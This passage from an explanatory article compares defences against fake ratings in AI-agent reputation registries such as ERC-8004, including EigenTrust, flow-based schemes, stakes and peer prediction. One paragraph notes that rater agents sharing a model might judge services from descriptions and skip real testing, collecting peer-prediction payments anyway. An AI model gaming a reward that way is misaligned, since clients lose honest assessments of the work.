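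No method of averaging helps much when an agent has very few ratings. At the start of December 2026, the commercial tracker behind ASPERN's *Rating changes* counted 236,802 rated agents, of which 92 per cent had exactly one rater, whom two fake raters can outvote under any of these rules.

A platform can discount short records instead. Cairn, the rating system in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, does this with a statistical model that gives less weight to thin evidence. In a simple version of the idea, every agent starts with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

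score = (successes + 1) / (ratings + 2)

Under this rule, one good rating gives an agent a score of 0.67, and it needs eight in a row to reach 0.9. This is a bigger obstacle for honest newcomers than for cheats, because eight fake ratings cost about two cents on Base, while an honest newcomer has to find eight satisfied clients.

### Limits per reviewer and per operator

Counting each reviewer only once per agent stops the simplest inflation, where one account rates the same agent repeatedly, as an account on Base did 1,181 times. A cheater then has to open more accounts, so Xiong and colleagues recommend grouping reviewers by who funded them, or by a verified identity, and limiting how much each group can contribute. They would also extend the ban on self-rating to every account in the owner's funding group. If each funder counted once per agent, the 21,863 ratings from one group on BNB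 Smart Chain would shrink to 312, one for each agent it rated.

This limit depends on tracing who funded each account, so separately funded accounts would escape it, and honest strangers who used the same exchange might have to share one vote.

QENDRO, a question-and-answer site for agents that opened in June 2026, doesn't let agents registered under the same owner's email raise each other's reputation, as its developer, Constantin T, explains in *Building a public Q&A commons where AI agents peer-rate each other's answers*. This stops an operator who makes no effort to hide, but others can get around the rule with a second email address, which is free. When the developer described the site, a single operator's agents had supplied its starting content, so the rule had not yet been tested against operators trying to evade it.

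The draft standard ERC-8294 would apply a similar limit to independent checks of an agent's work. According to *Pocket Network Foundation 聯手推 ERC-8294，強化以太坊去中心化 AI 代理驗證* (林, 2026), a client could specify how many validators it wants and how many separate operators must run them. Each network would choose its validators and set any rewards and penalties.

### Ratings that need proof of a transaction

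Xiong and colleagues also recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. If that is too strict at first, the registry could report ratings with and without such a reference separately. The strict rule would exclude people who rate agents they have never hired, but it would also have excluded nearly all the ratings in the registries Xiong and colleagues studied.

A colluding agent and client can transact with each other. Suppose the repair agent's operator controls six client accounts, and each one pays the agent $10 and gives it a rating of 100. The $60 goes back to the operator, who loses only the fees. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent payments by researchers at the payments company Circle, reports an average fee of about 1.7 cents per payment. Including the rating fees on Base, the six ratings backed by payments would cost about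 12 cents, compared with less than 2 cents for six unbacked ones.

A commission is a better deterrent. If the marketplace kept 15 per cent of each payment, the operator would lose $9. The operator could respond by selling six one-cent jobs, so the marketplace would also have to give more weight to larger payments. Ratings from clients who buy small jobs would then count for less, and ratings from clients of free services would not count.

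### Trust that starts from known parties

Another approach gives more weight to agents that trusted agents trust. The best-known example is EigenTrust, which Sepandar Kamvar, Mario Schlosser and Hector Garcia-Molina published in 2003 for file-sharing networks. As Prost (2026), in *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, explains, each member's past experience becomes a set of trust shares, and the algorithm derives everyone's overall score from all the shares together. It does so in repeated rounds:

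new score of an agent = sum over all agents of (their current score × the share of their trust that goes to this agent)

Suppose agent A gives three quarters of its trust to B and one quarter to C. B gives all its trust to A, and C divides its trust equally between A and B. All three start with a score of 0.333. In the first round, A receives all of B's score and half of C's, for a total of 0.5.

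| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.458 | 0.417 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.479 | 0.406 | 0.115 |
| Final | 0.471 | 0.412 | 0.118 |

C can exploit this procedure by creating a fake agent, D, and giving it all of C's trust, while D gives all of its trust to C. A still sends C a quarter of its score in each round, but C and D send nothing back, so they eventually hold all the trust in the network.

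EigenTrust counters such loops with a set of pre-trusted members. Suppose A is the only pre-trusted member, and in each round every agent passes on 80 per cent of its score while the other 20 per cent returns to A. C and D then settle at a combined score of 0.385, and adding more fakes to the loop doesn't increase that total. The fakes can't take over the network, but they still about double C's own score, to 0.214 from the 0.106 it would have if it had kept sharing its trust with A and B. An honest newcomer whom nobody trusts yet has a score of zero, and whoever picks the pre-trusted members has a lot of power.

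### Cheng and Friedman's theorem

A general reason for starting from known parties is that no symmetric reputation function is Sybil-proof, as Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*. The computer scientist Jonathan Traupman describes a function as symmetric if relabelling the agents leaves the scores unchanged, which means that the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings and not on who the agents are. A function is Sybil-proof if nobody can get a better score by creating fake identities.

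In the proof, a cheat copies the whole network by creating one fake for each agent and having the fakes rate each other exactly as the originals did. The top-rated agent's fake has the same position in the copy as that agent has in the original. A symmetric function has to give both of them the same score, so the cheat owns an agent that ties for first place.

Some asymmetric functions are Sybil-proof, including ones that measure how much trust can flow to an agent from a fixed starting point. These functions give each link a limited capacity. Suppose honest agents have only two links to a group of fakes, each with a capacity of 10. The fakes can give each other links of any size, but no more than 20 units of trust can reach them from outside. *Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) uses this principle to limit an attacker's bogus votes to the number of trust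 links from honest users. An attacker with 10,000 fake accounts and three such links would get at most three votes.

The guarantee has limits. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, argue that resisting the most profitable attacks takes stronger conditions than Cheng and Friedman's. *MeritRank* (2022) points out that when reputation travels along paths, every fake account on a path can have a positive reputation. If 100 fake accounts are all reached through the same 20 units of capacity, each may score up to 20, so a client who treats each score as a safe spending limit could lose 2,000 in total.

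### Flow ratings from real payments

Ramji and colleagues tested flow ratings on 66 million agent payments from March to August 2026, worth $6.1 million in total. Their system, Anduin, rates providers separately for each buyer. It finds other buyers who have paid a provider this buyer already uses, then finds the other providers those buyers have paid.

Suppose you have paid a translation service $4. A second buyer has paid the same service $1 and a repair agent $8. The route from you to the repair agent can carry only $1, the size of its narrowest link. A fake buyer can "pay" its own operator's agent $1,000 and lose only the fee, but the route from you to that agent can carry no more than the fake buyer really paid the translation service. Ramji and colleagues prove that an attacker who spends m dollars with outside providers can gain a rating of at most m, no matter how many fakes the attacker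 uses.

The researchers compared rules using 813 buyers who later paid a provider for the first time. They checked how often each rule had ranked that provider first and how much it would cost to push a fake provider up all 813 lists.

| Ranking rule | Next provider ranked first | Cost of first place | Cost of a top-25 place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments received from anyone | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
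| Money received from buyers with a shared provider | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Number of buyers with a shared provider | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Best flow rule | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The best flow rule was about as accurate as counting similar buyers, but cheating it to reach first place cost 23 times as much. Cheating to reach the top 25 cost 11 times as much. Even a cheating cost of $8,259 is only a fifth of what the 813 buyers had spent, so an attacker who could steal more than $8,259 would still profit.

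The test shows which provider a buyer chose next, but not whether the buyer was satisfied. The proof also assumes that the attacker controls none of the providers the buyer already uses. If the attacker has a deal with one of them, the payments meant to make cheating expensive can return to the attacker. A buyer with no payment history gets no ratings from Anduin, and a new provider has no rating for a buyer until someone who shares a provider with that buyer pays it.

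### AgentValve

AgentValve, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in October 2026, addresses the problem of many fakes drawing on the same trust. A client can pay an agent only if the paths of trust between them have enough spare capacity, which the system reserves until the client reports back. Good feedback releases the capacity and adds a direct link with capacity equal to the payment. Neutral feedback only releases the capacity, and bad feedback destroys it. If honest agents' links to a group of fakes have a total capacity of 20, the group can put at most 20 at risk at any one time.

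To test this, the researchers built a trust network of 1,055 accounts from Ethereum transactions, treated five regions of it as hostile, one at a time, and attached up to 10,000 fake accounts to each. The amount at risk didn't change. Rules that relied on the total number or value of positive ratings would have let it grow 10,000-fold. The result mostly confirms that the software works as designed, since the limit follows from the mathematics.

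AgentValve's more informative results concern honest users. It accepted only 50 of 100 sample payments on the Ethereum network when each payment could use up to eight paths of up to ten links. Of the 50 it rejected, 44 would have failed with any number of paths of any length, because the network contained too little trust. In a denser artificial network of 8,192 agents, it accepted 99 per cent of payments with two paths of up to eight links each.

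Authorising a payment over a direct link costs about $0.04 to $0.21 on Ethereum. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent, so AgentValve makes sense only for larger jobs. A new provider can buy its initial trust from a designated honest agent by paying a non-refundable dollar for each dollar of capacity. This charge makes fake providers expensive to set up, but it applies equally to honest newcomers.

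Zhang and colleagues state that the limit applies at a single moment, not to losses over time. If a client fails to report a fraud before the deadline, the capacity becomes available again, and the same agent can cheat the next client. Malicious clients can also do damage with false complaints. If paths can have ten links, $1 paid to honest agents lets an attacker destroy up to $9 of trust between other honest agents.

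### Stakes and fees

A stake is a deposit that its owner loses after misconduct. One contributor to a public discussion thread titled *ERC-8004* proposed that every agent deposit a stake that grows with the value of the tasks it accepts. Independent validators would judge complaints. If a majority agreed with the client, the system would destroy part of the stake and give the rest to the client. Someone who wanted 10,000 fake agents would need 10,000 stakes. Xiong and colleagues would apply the same principle to raters, so that a rating costs more when it has more influence.

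Suppose a false rating earns an operator $5, and disputes expose one false rating in four. As with random audits, the stake must then exceed $20 to make false ratings unprofitable. If each stake is locked up for a month, an honest client that rates 50 agents a month needs about $1,000 in deposits. A large company could easily afford this, but a hobbyist would probably stop rating.

If influence is proportional to stake, splitting $100 among many accounts gains nothing, but rich participants can buy as much influence as they like. Prost gives the example of Steemit, a social network where the weight of a vote grows with the voter's stake. Any rule that gives small stakes more influence per dollar reduces this advantage but also rewards people for opening fake accounts. For example, if influence grows with the square root of the stake, $100 in one account has an influence of 10, while 100 accounts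 with $1 each have a combined influence of 100.

The contributor in the discussion thread suggested that agents with a good record could deposit less. These agents could also lend their reputation to newcomers, and would lose part of it if the newcomer cheated. Lending helps newcomers enter, but only if an established competitor is willing to back them.

Stakes also require someone to decide disputes. When the work is marketing copy, the judges face the same difficulty as the original raters. A fixed deduction avoids the need for judges. Stack Overflow, for instance, takes one reputation point from anyone who votes down an answer, which discourages careless criticism but also penalizes justified criticism.

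### Peer prediction and the truth serum

A platform can also pay raters in a way that makes honesty profitable, even if nobody knows the right answer. In peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, the platform uses each rater's report to predict what another rater will say, and pays the first rater according to the prediction's accuracy.

Suppose half of all repair services are good. Good ones satisfy 80 per cent of their clients and bad ones satisfy 20 per cent. If you were satisfied, the service is probably good, and the chance that another client was satisfied too is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If you were not, that chance is 0.32. The platform pays

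10 × (1 − error²)

where the error is the difference between the predicted chance and the other client's report, which counts as 1 for "satisfied" and 0 for "dissatisfied".

| Your report | Other client reports "satisfied" | Other client reports "dissatisfied" |
|---|---|---|
| "Satisfied" | 9.0 | 5.4 |
| "Dissatisfied" | 5.4 | 9.0 |

If you were satisfied and expect the other client to be honest, reporting honestly earns you 0.68 × 9.0 + 0.32 × 5.4 = 7.8 on average, while lying earns 6.5. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by being the only one to lie.

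In another equilibrium, all the raters report "satisfied" every time, and each earns 9.0 without trying the service. Agents that run on the same model may not have to agree on a report in advance, because they will often reach the same verdict if they judge the service from its description. This is also why a thousand of their votes can count for no more than a few independent ones. The shared verdict may predict another agent's report better than a real test would, in which case the payments would reward agents for reading the description and skipping the test.

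Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, also asks raters to predict how others will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than the raters predicted:

payment for an answer = ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose all the raters predict that 20 per cent will report a failure, and 30 per cent do. "Failed" scores ln(0.30 / 0.20) = 0.41, and "worked" scores ln(0.70 / 0.80) = −0.13. This encourages people with unusual experiences to report them, because someone who has seen a service fail tends to think failures are more common than others expect, and so expects an honest report to score higher.

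Raters can also game the serum by coordinating. They could all answer "worked" and predict that only 1 per cent will say so. Each answer then scores ln(1 / 0.01) = 4.6. Prelec's method penalises inaccurate predictions, but if the penalty has half the weight of the answer score, each rater still keeps 2.3. The honest raters in the previous example would average about 0.01 under the same weighting. If the penalty has full weight, scores across the whole group sum to zero, so colluders average as much as honest raters and avoid the work of testing.

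Prost notes that both methods assume raters don't collude. Its proposed system for ranking scientific papers uses them as only one part, alongside later evidence from independent accounts. The system ranks authors by their weakest signal instead of a weighted sum, so many votes can't make up for poor results elsewhere. In simulations, fake accounts and rating rings lost rank unless they cheated only slightly. But the ranking also reflected the quality of honest authors less accurately, and the system rarely settled criticism because the evidence it needed was seldom available.

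### What ERC-8004 has adopted

The first draft of the standard let a client rate an agent only with that agent's permission (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025, *ERC-8004*). A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, limited scores to between 0 and 100 but included the caveat that permission "only partially mitigates spam". A dishonest agent can give permission to fake clients it controls, and any agent could refuse permission to clients who seem likely to complain. Contributors to the discussion thread asked the designers to drop the requirement, and the deployed registry doesn't have it.

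The final version also dropped the fixed scale. Before the launch, the news site HODL FM reported that this version would accept decimals, negative numbers and values above 100, so that the registry could also store figures such as revenue.

The table shows how the main rules stood when Xiong and colleagues studied the registries in the first half of 2026.

| Rule | Position in the deployed registries |
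|---|---|
| Owners and operators can't rate their own agent | Adopted, but checks only the account address |
| Clients choose which reviewers to count | Adopted, with no standard way to choose them |
| Median or trimmed mean | Proposed; the registry returns a plain mean |
| Fixed unit and range for each type of rating | Proposed; a modified version called Nuwa limits values to 0–100 |
| Limits per reviewer and per funder | Proposed |
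| Proof of a payment or task | Optional and unchecked |
| Stakes or costs that grow with influence | Proposed |

Xiong and colleagues have not tested their proposals. The designers froze the specification before the launch, so new rules may appear first in software that reads the registry. One such service, Helixa, already calculates its own score for agents on Base instead of using the plain mean, though only clients that use Helixa benefit. Because the ratings are public, any other client could take a median, count each reviewer once and ignore ratings without proof of payment, but this would leave few ratings for most agents.
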